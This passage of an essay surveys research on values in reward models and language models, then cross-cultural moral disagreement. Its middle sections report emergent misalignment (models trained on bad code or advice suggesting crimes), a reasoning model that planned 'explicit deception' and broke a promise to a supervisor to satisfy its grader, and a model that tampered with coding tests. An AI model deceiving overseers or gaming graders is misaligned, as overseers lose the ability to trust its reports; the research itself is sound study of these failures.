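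*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested how general this difference is across ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. The study used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The models scored answers drawn from two dictionaries of words that psychologists had compiled. The first dictionary sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("friends", "love").

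When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The reversal matters because a model that simply gave the word "success" high scores would do so for either question. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations, and they were relative, since both groups put words like "love" near the top. On average, the ten top-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

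The second dictionary covers five moral categories. When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher on both questions, so those differences may have more to do with the words than with values.

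Christian and colleagues then looked for the source of the difference in the language models themselves. A small Llama and a small Gemma showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words, both in their assistant versions and in the versions that had only been pretrained.

The researchers also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model. To do so, they reversed the RLHF formula that turns a starting model and a set of scores into an ideal policy. If one model gives an answer probability *p* and another gives it *q*, then ln *q* − ln *p* is, up to a scale and a constant, the score that would turn the first model into the second. Very rare tokens cause trouble here. If *p* is 10⁻¹² and *q* is 10⁻⁹, the score is 6.9, although neither model would ever give that answer. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the difference by the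 average probability:

score = ½(*p* + *q*)(ln *q* − ln *p*)

The rare token's score falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁹. If Gemma produced "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama produced it 50% of the time, the word would score 0.3 × ln 5, or about 0.48. When Llama was scored relative to Gemma, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of the two model families, with models ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size.

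The best evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves, starting from a small Llama and a small Gemma and using identical data and settings. Every 1,000 steps, they used each model to score the full vocabulary. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training and then persisted. Training made the models more similar. The Gemma-based model's score for "choice" rose and its score for "neighbors" fell, while the Llama-based model's score for "families" rose and its score for "decision" fell. Across runs with different amounts of data, reducing the gap substantially required roughly 100,000 comparisons.

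In two cases, differences between reward models persisted even after training on many comparisons. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the others after the largest run, of 106,000 comparisons. Another research group's Llama-based and Gemma-based models still differed strikingly from each other after more than 630,000. That group's method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to produce text, and it may preserve the model's leanings as well.

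A reward model's values come partly from its raters and partly from its pretraining. Raters seldom choose between "love" and "freedom" as one-word answers, so preference data constrain the scores for such answers only indirectly. The pretrained language model supplies many of the assumptions that fill the gaps. Two reward models can both do well on the usual tests and still rank answers differently in cases the comparisons don't cover.

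This doesn't show which model is closer to the raters, because nobody asked the raters what the greatest thing is. A preference between single words may also make little difference to a paragraph of advice about a friend's novel. But pretraining text also records human judgment, from writers no developer selected. Coyne's question about why a rater's judgment should count applies to these writers too, and developers who choose a base model for its performance are unlikely to have asked it.

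### Moral categories in the model's activity

Scores show what a model ranks highly but not how it represents moral concerns. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of 14 language models (seven base models and their assistant versions). The study used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

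For each of these foundations, they gave a model about 200 short scenarios and averaged the numbers that represented them at a given layer. They then subtracted the average for other kinds of scenario. This gave a direction in the model's internal space along which any new text can be placed. To check whether the directions matched human categories, they used Reddit posts that people had already labelled by foundation.

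In all seven base models, posts with a given label tended to lie further along the matching direction than comparison posts. The separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If both groups of posts followed bell curves of the same width, a labelled post would lie further along than a comparison post about 55% of the time at the low end and 69% at the high end, compared with 50% by chance. Even these figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best. The models' categories therefore resemble people's only loosely.

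The moral categories were already present before the models were trained as assistants, and that training changed only their strength. It made care more distinct in the smaller Llama and made all five foundations less distinct in the smallest Qwen. This fits Christian and colleagues' finding that the leanings of reward models begin in pretraining.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the directions influence a model's outputs. While a model answered a standard moral questionnaire, they added varying amounts of one direction to its internal state. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's endorsement of the corresponding foundation rose steadily with the amount added, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. Some changes carried over to political questions. Strengthening loyalty, authority or sanctity tended to produce more conservative answers, a link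 that psychologists also find in people.

The paper presents these results as support for the view that morality has several irreducible parts, against theories that reduce it to harm. That seems too strong, because the researchers supplied the five categories, and subtracting averages would probably yield distinct directions for most sets of scenarios that differ in content. Distinct directions could also share a common component. Distinguishing a betrayal from an act of cruelty is only part of moral judgment, since a model might do it reliably and still be wrong about which is worse.

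### Grammar, prices and right and wrong

Some models don't separate kinds of value enough. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. People rated grammar and morality almost independently, with a correlation of 0.05 between the two ratings.

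For Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, the correlation was 0.46. The model gave the grammatically correct sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. Many other open models also mixed up grammar and moral value, but the commercial models in the study did not.

The researchers also added a watch or clock to each scene, priced from about $25 to several thousand dollars, and asked the models to rate economic value. Even some commercial models gave higher ratings when the act was morally better. These results are harder to interpret because the researchers compared the ratings with shop prices, not with people's ratings. A model that gave a high economic value to a scene with a kidney donation may have included the monetary value of the kidney.

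The influence was mostly one-way, since bad grammar hardly affected moral ratings. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction inside Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Irrelevant moral information had apparently been interfering with those ratings. The overlap was already present in base models. Cho and colleagues suggest that it arises partly because people use "good" for deeds, sentences and objects alike, and that training on rewards may reinforce it.

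### Bad code and bad advice

Cho and colleagues suspect that this overlap also explains emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on one narrow kind of bad output leads it to behave badly in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the dataset presented as educational.

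*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result with wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers in the same areas did not cause this misalignment.

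Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when a grader gave high scores to bad answers. The model received only a score for each answer, much as it would from a reward model, with no instruction to be malicious elsewhere. Subtly wrong answers, which raters are most likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, 25% bad examples were enough to cause mild misalignment for health advice, but code required 75%.

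Training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to remove nearly all of the effect. A similar amount of good health advice worked almost as well, even though the original training had been on code.

### A kind of badness or a kind of character

Insecure code, a wrong dosage and a bank robbery have little in common descriptively, but people would condemn all three. One explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model has learned to group them as bad, so making one more likely makes the others more likely too. The educational dataset supports this explanation, since its code was just as insecure but supplying it was not wrong. We might also expect such grouping if language models are not evaluative outsiders and have picked up people's groupings from how people talk. The results on grammar and prices show that a model can conflate different kinds of value before anyone trains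 it to misbehave, although Cho and colleagues have not yet tested whether this is connected to emergent misalignment.

Wang and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the model adopts a character. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, and a model that has to produce bad answers can do so by imitating a speaker who would give them. The researchers looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, each active on relatively few texts. Out of 2.1 million features, the one that best controlled the misalignment was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning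 of some reasoning models that had learned to give bad answers.

Good conduct also spreads, and how it spreads helps to distinguish the two explanations. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, trained a small model to respond well to harmful requests of one type, either harassment or illegal acts. They prepared four versions of the answers, each following a different constitution. Three constitutions drew on consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, and the fourth required an AI system to be subordinate to humans. Every version made the model safer in general, including on types of request left out of the training data. But each version also led the model to endorse statements typical of the constitution it followed. If training only moved a model along a single scale from bad to good, the four versions should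 not have produced different moral outlooks.

This favours the character explanation. But each constitution had shaped the wording of the answers, so a model could have learned a style of moral argument from them without adopting anything as unified as a character.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the source of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on the stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers made from the same content did. The effect of bad content apparently depends on whether the model has to give the bad answers itself.

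Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge both explanations in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, arguing that the spread is ordinary generalisation from similar cases. They measured how far each of 822 prompts from real users lay from the average training prompt inside the original model. After training, the model's worst answers tended to be on the nearest prompts, and the correlation between distance and badness averaged −0.73. They averaged the prompts in small groups and reported the best layer, both of which make a correlation look stronger. Models that had simply been told to be evil showed no consistent trend. The same bad content caused about half as much misalignment when it was written as code as when it was written as advice.

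Li and colleagues also compared the internal directions that separated bad answers from good ones after different kinds of training. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). When the researchers removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. This increase is hard to explain if the model represents badness along a single dimension.

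Distance from the training prompts explains which prompts a model misbehaves on, but it doesn't explain the form the misbehaviour takes. The training prompts were ordinary questions about health or money, so closeness to them might explain why a model answers other ordinary questions wrongly, but not why it recommends robbing a bank. Something has to connect poor advice with crime, and either a grouping of bad things or a character could do that. The contrast with models told to be evil is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an instruction applies to every prompt, while a character learned from examples might appear mainly in situations like those examples.

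The evidence therefore counts against the simplest version of each explanation, in which there is a single scale of badness or a single villainous character behind every case. Wang and colleagues themselves found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Several overlapping characters would fit these results better. The two explanations are also more alike than they first appear, because the main thing a villain's thefts, lies and cruelties have in common is that people disapprove of them.

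Training a reward model on judgments in one area can therefore change behaviour in areas that no rater considered. Sometimes this will help a model classify new cases correctly, as it did when training on harassment carried over to other harms. But raters who reward plausible medical errors may also be teaching a model to behave badly outside medicine.

### Being good and being judged good

Even a reward model that scored every answer correctly might train a policy that aims only at a high score. Such a policy would behave differently from one that aims at good answers only if the grader stopped rewarding good answers. This worry is more specific than the worry that optimisation will exploit errors in an imperfect score, which can happen even if the policy doesn't represent a grader at all.

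*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to separate the two aims. The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, and then checked whether its behaviour followed. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another. In a second set, the preferences were swapped. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks.

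The researchers had to give the grader and the users opposite preferences, because a model that learned only that graders like double quotation marks might infer that users like them too, and use them to please the users. They checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, although the model meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

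They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the documents set it against the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the results changed much less over the run, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

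A second experiment tested honesty instead of the choice of quotation marks. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise. The last column compares the two rates in log-odds, ln(rate/(1 − rate)), the scale the researchers used for coding style.

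| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one trial, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader's tests would fail unless it finished the task. It described its own plan as "explicit deception", made the promise, and broke it. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

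Learning to cheat on tests had a similar effect in other models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tests by tampering with them. On one coding choice, the grader's preference shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the shifts were 2 and 15 points.

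The o3 results come from a single training run and from versions without the safety training a released model would get. The researchers also had to refine the documents repeatedly before the method worked, and training on the documents may have changed more than the model's beliefs. These problems make the exact percentages uncertain. They are a weaker explanation for why the late version responded so much more strongly than the early one, since both went through the same procedure.

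The graders in this run were also not moral reward models. The documents described an automatic code grader, so the findings apply to RLHF only by analogy, though the analogy is close in the relevant respect. A late version that believed its grader rewarded honesty kept its promise 91% of the time. A developer who saw only those trials would have had good reason to call it honest, and more scores from the same grader would not have corrected that mistake.

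Siding with the leadership would not have made the model good either, because the preferences of users and executives can be as mistaken as a grader's. The experiment shows which authority a model follows when authorities conflict, and in the promise-keeping test the leadership happened to want honesty. To test whether a model values honesty for its own sake, researchers would need a version of the experiment in which the documents report that the grader, the users and the leadership all want the model to lie.

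## How moral judgments differ between cultures

A model that valued honesty for its own sake would still need some idea of what honesty requires, and people raised in different cultures disagree about what such values require. The Greek historian Herodotus reports that King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. They said no sum would be enough. He then asked some Callatiae, an Indian people who ate their dead parents, what payment they would accept to burn the bodies instead, and they begged him not to mention something so dreadful.

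The Greeks and the Callatiae both seem to have thought that children should honour their dead parents, but to have disagreed about which kind of funeral honours them. Other disagreements between cultures have other sources, and what a learner would need depends on the source.

| Source of the disagreement | Example | What a learner would need |
|---|---|---|
| Different factual beliefs | One group thinks of borrowers as desperate, another as investors | More facts, including what each group believes |
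| Different weights on shared values | Both groups want to save lives, but one gives children more priority | A variable for the group |
| Different standards for the same thick concept | Both groups condemn disrespect for the dead, but only one thinks that burning a body is disrespectful | The group's evaluative outlook, unless its standard is easy to describe |
| A concept that only one group has | One group thinks that a death pollutes the family | The group's evaluative outlook |

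### Different beliefs about the facts

In a 1939 article, the psychologist Karl Duncker argued that apparent moral differences often reflect different understandings of a situation. *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* (Ragsdale, 2003) recounts Duncker's example of lending money at interest, which people in biblical times condemned as usury and most people now accept. Early borrowers generally took loans to meet vital needs, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting them. Under capitalism, borrowers often use loans to make a profit, and interest gives the lender a share of it. Duncker concluded that the meaning of lending had changed while people's valuation of usury had stayed the same.

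A learner could account for the change in attitudes toward lending at interest if its data included why each borrower wanted the money. Suppose it is trained on 100 ancient verdicts that condemn such lending and 100 modern ones that accept it. If the data records only that the lender charged interest, the learner's best estimate of the probability of condemnation is one half. With the borrowers' reasons added, a single rule against profiting from desperation may fit all 200 verdicts. The rule also predicts that people today will condemn a lender who charges a starving family high interest, as many do.

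However, Deuteronomy allowed Israelites to charge interest to foreigners but not to each other. Unless the foreigners were mostly merchants, loyalty to one's own people mattered as well as the borrower's need.

When two groups share a standard and one has its facts wrong, that group is mistaken by its own standard. A learner should use the group's beliefs to predict its verdicts, but should apply the shared standard to the actual facts to sort cases correctly.

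Duncker's hypothesis becomes hard to test if "meaning" covers too much. Ragsdale applies it to abortion, where the two sides often disagree about whether a fetus is fully human. But people who agree on every biological fact about a fetus can still disagree about whether it is fully human, so that belief seems partly moral. If the meaning of an act includes anything that leads people to judge it differently, no disagreement could count against the hypothesis.

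### The Hopi children's birds

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that no difference in factual beliefs could explain. *Hopi Ethics* (1954) reports his study of the Hopi, a Native American people of the Southwest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes his best-known case, in which Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom survived long. An informant told Brandt, "Nobody objects to this."

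Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain why his informants' attitudes differed from those typical of white Americans. His informants did not believe either that animals feel no pain or that animals are rewarded in the afterlife for their suffering. He found no other plausible explanation of this kind and concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude".

Following Duncker, Michele Moody-Adams objects that acts and words have meanings peculiar to their culture, so Brandt couldn't be certain that the Hopi and the white Americans were judging the same thing. The encyclopedia replies that if observation and interviews are this unreliable, they can't support the opposite view either, that people would agree once they knew the facts. It also suggests that careful fieldwork can be more reliable.

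That seems fair, but Brandt could rule out only the beliefs he thought to ask about. The disagreement may also have arisen because Hopi adults gave the birds' pain very little weight, or because they had a different standard for what counts as cruel, and his result doesn't show which. It might have helped to ask whether the game would be better if the birds came to no harm, since an adult who said yes would be giving the pain some weight.

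### Different weights on shared values

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of how people weigh moral considerations. It used an online game to collect 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, an average of about 17 decisions per person. In each dilemma, a self-driving car could not avoid killing one of two groups, and the player chose which. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, their social status and whether they were crossing the road legally.

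The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones. Only one group survives when a dilemma sets young against old, so players chose the young roughly three times in four.

The game told players exactly who would die, so they had no reason to disagree about the outcomes. This makes it better evidence than Brandt's for differences in weight. Awad and colleagues estimated the nine preferences separately for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then grouped countries with similar results. Three clusters emerged:

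- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin American countries, along with France and some places that France once governed or influenced.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women over men. All three clusters gave about the same weight to whether pedestrians were obeying the law. The researchers compared countries in standard deviations, which can make clusters look far apart on a preference that varies little in absolute terms.

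Groups that value the same things can still reach opposite verdicts if they weight those things differently. Suppose two groups value each life at 1 and add *c* if the life is a child's. A car must kill either one child or two elderly people. The child counts for 1 + *c* and the elderly people for 2 in total, so a group spares the child if *c* is greater than 1. If *c* is 0.5 in the first group and 2 in the second, the first spares the elderly people and the second spares the child. A learner that pooled their choices might settle on the average, 1.25, and would then get the first group's verdict wrong.

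The remedy is to label each choice with the group it came from. The learner can then estimate separate weights for each group, which makes 27 weights for three clusters and nine factors. This requires no new facts about the accident.

Some groups give no weight to a fact that others consider important. The encyclopedia reports a study of ten societies by Clark Barrett and colleagues, in which a person's intentions greatly affected how both Western groups judged an act but had little or no effect in some small-scale societies. In another study, rural Mayans in the Mexican state of Chiapas did not consider causing harm worse than allowing the same harm, while Mayans in a nearby city did. A learner could represent this as a weight of zero if its descriptions record what people intended and what they did.

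Differences in weights are often hard to tell from differences in beliefs. Players from poorer countries, or from countries with weaker legal institutions, were more tolerant of people who crossed the road illegally. Awad and colleagues presume that this is because these players live where people break rules more often and are punished less. If so, crossing against the light may be reckless in one city and the normal way to cross in another, which would be the kind of difference Duncker described.

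*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* compared attitudes in Britain and Japan, and found that Japanese respondents had a much stronger preference for protecting pedestrians. This might reflect communitarian values, but it might also reflect recent news about accidents involving elderly drivers, or lower car ownership in Japan.

The Moral Machine's players were self-selected. Awad and colleagues describe them as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy population and warn policymakers against treating the results as the final word. Countries had between 101 and 448,125 respondents. At 17 decisions per respondent, the country with the fewest contributed only about 1,700 decisions, spread over nine factors. However, the clusters match groupings from earlier research on culture. They also reappeared among players who used only the pictures and never opened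 the written descriptions, so language is unlikely to explain them.

Even perfect estimates would not show which weights are right. Players from countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for sparing high-status characters, perhaps because regularly encountering inequality had shaped their moral preferences. In 2017 a German government commission ruled out distinctions based on personal features such as age, a rule that conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the experiment.

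### Different standards for the same word

People in two cultures may both want a fair division but disagree about what fairness is. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) used data from 25 populations to revise the questionnaire used in research on moral foundations theory. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes most of the people psychologists have studied.) The revision split the questionnaire's single fairness category into equality, which calls for identical shares, and proportionality, which calls for shares that match what each person contributed.

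Suppose three people earn $120 together, one working six hours and the others three hours each. A group that values equality would give each person $40, while a group that values proportionality would give $60 to the first and $30 to each of the others. A network trained on both groups' judgments might recommend $50, $35 and $35, which neither group would call fair.

In this case a group variable would still be enough, because each standard is a short formula. Other standards are harder to state. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen studied cultures of honour, in which a man must respond to an insult because it implies that he is weak enough to be bullied. They argued that such a culture survives among white people in the American South. In surveys, white southerners were more likely than northerners to say that someone who failed to respond violently to certain affronts was "not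 much of a man".

Nisbett and Cohen also sent employers letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version, he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to a fight, and in the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies the team analysed, southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern ones, but the two regions did not differ over the thief. In a laboratory study, an actor bumped into male students and swore at them. The insult roughly doubled the rise in the stress hormone cortisol among southerners and had almost no effect on northerners.

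According to the encyclopedia, this is evidence against Richard Boyd's prediction that agreement on non-moral facts would eliminate almost all ordinary moral disagreement. Northerners and southerners would presumably agree that the man in the bar insulted the applicant, and still disagree about what the applicant should have done. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser reply that the data show only that the two regions disapprove of such violence to different degrees, which would make this a difference in weights.

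The question is harder to settle because "insult" is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. If an insult in the South also shows everyone that its target is weak, then a southerner and a northerner who both call a remark insulting may not agree about what has happened, and the factual and moral parts of their disagreement are difficult to separate. An outside learner could collect examples of remarks that southerners think a man must answer, but it might need their sense of what makes a man look weak to classify a new remark.

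### Concepts that only one culture has

Atari and colleagues cite a study of Brahmins in India by Richard Shweder and his collaborators. The Brahmins considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because doing so violated practices concerned with "death pollution". Most Westerners have no such concept, so someone recording the facts about a haircut in Chicago probably wouldn't note whether the customer's father had just died.

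Once somebody has stated the rule, a learner can add those facts and apply it, but new cases are harder. The rule as stated doesn't specify whether a son may take a medicine that contains animal fat, or shave his head before surgery. A Brahmin who understands death pollution can at least ask whether these acts would interfere with the purpose of the mourning, while the outsider knows only two forbidden acts and a number of days. This outsider is in the same position as McDowell's, except that the insiders here are a real community.

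One could also treat death pollution as a factual belief, perhaps a false one. If Brahmins thought only that a haircut harms the dead in some way, the disagreement would be like the one in Duncker's example of lending. But calling something "pollution" already implies that one ought to avoid it, so a neutral description may leave out why they think the haircut is wrong.

Questionnaires are poorly suited to finding such concepts, because researchers write the questions using concepts they already have. Moral foundations theory links the Brahmins' rule to purity, a concern that, according to the theory, should appear in some form in every culture. This link lets researchers compare cultures, but "purity" might only roughly capture "death pollution", much as "good manners" only roughly captures "filial piety". Research that starts from people's own words can find more. When Atari and two colleagues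 built a model of moral values from the ground up in Iran, they identified *qeirat*, a word with no exact English equivalent that refers to a duty to guard and protect one's female relatives, partner, family and country.

A questionnaire may not measure the same thing everywhere, even if its words are familiar. Ragsdale asked people to explain the values they had ranked and found that their interpretations tended to vary with the ranking. Someone who ranked equality first understood it very differently from someone who ranked it last. Researchers check for this problem by testing for measurement invariance, which requires that people with the same underlying concern give similar answers wherever they live. A short form of the older moral foundations questionnaire failed this test across 27 countries, so a higher score for loyalty in one country than in another may not mean that people there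 care more about loyalty.

Atari and colleagues wrote new questions partly to fix this, and found that the revised questionnaire performed well across their populations. But the relationships between the foundations, and which foundations were most influential, varied by culture. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) quotes their warning that respondents had enough education to complete the surveys online, so the study probably missed many of the people whose concepts differ most from the researchers' own.

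### What cultures share

The strongest evidence of agreement comes from anthropologists' written records. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched accounts of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 cases where an account indicated whether people thought the behaviour good or bad, they thought it good. The exception came from the Pacific islands of Chuuk, where people could admire open theft as a display of dominance.

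This is strong evidence against the idea that morality varies without limit. The 60 societies could still give different verdicts, because headings such as "dividing resources fairly" don't specify which divisions are fair. People who favour the $40 shares and people who favour the $60 share would both count as valuing fairness. Curry and his colleagues also didn't measure what people do when helping their family conflicts with helping the group.

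*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* analyzed 30 societies and found support for at least five distinct kinds of moral concern, but the questions that best reflected each concern differed between Western and other societies. The broad categories seem widespread, but what falls under them varies.

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. They rated how appropriate 15 ordinary behaviours, such as singing, arguing and kissing, were in 10 situations, such as a library or a funeral. They also faced dilemmas between two kinds of concern, such as whether to cause someone pain or be disloyal to their own kin. Societies that gave more weight to protecting individuals had more permissive norms in general, especially about behaviour considered vulgar, but were less permissive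 about behaviour with bad consequences for others in particular situations.

A difference in weights could explain this pattern only if people agree about which acts are vulgar or inconsiderate. To check, the researchers asked what someone who disapproved of each behaviour would mainly object to, and split the societies into a more and a less individualistic half based on their morality. The objections followed a similar pattern in both halves. This is some evidence that standards for what counts as vulgar or inconsiderate are widely shared, at least for conduct in libraries and on buses.

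The check is coarse, however. On average, only 326 people gave an objection for each combination of behaviour and situation, which is fewer than four per society. If one society had an unusual idea of vulgarity, the average for 45 societies would hide it. Participants, more than half of whom were students, also had to choose from a few ready-made objections.

### When one set of facts is not enough

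To capture morality across cultures from a single descriptive base, a learner would need one list of non-evaluative facts that determines every group's verdicts once the learner knows how each group uses those facts. Disagreements about lending can fit this account, because the learner can add the borrower's circumstances and people's beliefs about those circumstances to the list. Disagreements about children and the elderly in the Moral Machine also fit, because the groups give different weights to the same facts, and the learner could estimate a new group's weights from a modest number of its choices.

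Differences in how cultures weigh moral considerations rule out a single score for everyone, unless someone decides whose weights to use or how to combine them. Formal results show what goes wrong when a model averages over groups that its data doesn't identify.

When cultures apply different standards, or one lacks a concept that another has, the list of facts may be incomplete. Before meeting the Brahmins, a researcher would not have known to include the date of a father's death, and could not work out which other facts to include just from knowing that somebody is a Brahmin. If the concept is also shapeless, no finite list would be enough. The learner would have to acquire the outlook from which people apply the concept, and a label identifying their group would not supply it.

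This does not refute supervenience, since facts about a culture's practices and history are themselves descriptive. However, perhaps nobody outside the culture knows how to describe the relevant facts in neutral terms. Reading what insiders have written may help, because their use of "disrespect" or *qeirat* shows which facts they notice. But an outlook that people pass on mainly through speech and ritual will leave fewer traces in text.

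### Moral Twin Earth

If two communities agree on all the non-moral facts but apply "right" to different acts, they might disagree about what is right, or they might mean different things by the word. Boyd holds that moral words refer to whatever regulates their use. Horgan and Timmons objected to this view with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, where duty rather than happiness regulates the use of moral words.

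They adapted an earlier thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. On Putnam's Twin Earth, the clear liquid in rivers and lakes is XYZ, a different compound from H2O, and people there call it "water". A visitor from Earth who says "That isn't water" does not contradict them, because their word refers to XYZ. Once everybody knows the chemistry, they have nothing left to argue about.

Horgan and Timmons suggest that Earthlings and Twin Earthlings might differ morally because of temperament, with Twin Earthlings more prone to guilt and less to sympathy. A man might promise his dying friend to spend the friend's savings on a monument, then learn that the money could save lives at a hospital. An Earthling would say it is right to give the money to the hospital, and a Twin Earthling would say it isn't. On Boyd's theory, each is correct about a different property, so they have no more to argue about than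 the two users of "water". But the man still has to spend the money on one or the other, and they would surely keep arguing about which.

Naturalists have replies other than doubting intuitions about imaginary planets. David Brink argues that speakers on both planets intend "right" to pick out acts that people can justify to one another. If so, the word refers to the same property in both places, and speakers on at least one planet are wrong about which acts have it. This restores the disagreement, but Brink needs an account of justification that does not depend on one planet's moral outlook. David Copp allows that the two words may differ in meaning yet be used similarly enough for translators to treat them as equivalent. The disagreement about the hospital would then be real, because the two sides recommend incompatible actions, even though both verdicts could be true.

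*The Relativistic Car*, an article on the ethics of self-driving vehicles, explains that a relativist can accept that the Earthling and the Twin Earthling are both right, each for the members of their own culture. Gilbert Harman compared this to physics. People once argued about whether an object was really moving, without realising that it can be at rest relative to one thing and moving relative to another. On this account, the two speakers feel that they contradict each other because neither has noticed that rightness is also relative.

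Relativists still have to explain what people should do when members of different cultures meet. If a driver from a country that favours the young takes her self-driving car to a country that does not, relativism alone does not settle whether the car should follow her standard or that of the pedestrians in front of it. Someone has to choose between the two standards, and that looks like the sort of moral question the theory was supposed to make relative.

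Real cultures are less separate than the two planets. They trade, intermarry and borrow one another's arguments, and they seem to praise many of the same kinds of conduct, judging by the records that Curry and his colleagues studied. The Hopi and the white Americans of Brandt's day may come closest to the two planets, if Brandt was right that no factual belief divided them.

The thought experiment also affects what counts as sorting cases correctly. If one reward model predicts Earth's verdicts perfectly and another predicts Twin Earth's, Boyd and the relativist can both count each model as correct for its own planet. If Brink is correct, at least one model gives wrong answers about what is morally right, even though it predicts every verdict on its planet correctly.

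## Tests of reward models against people in different countries

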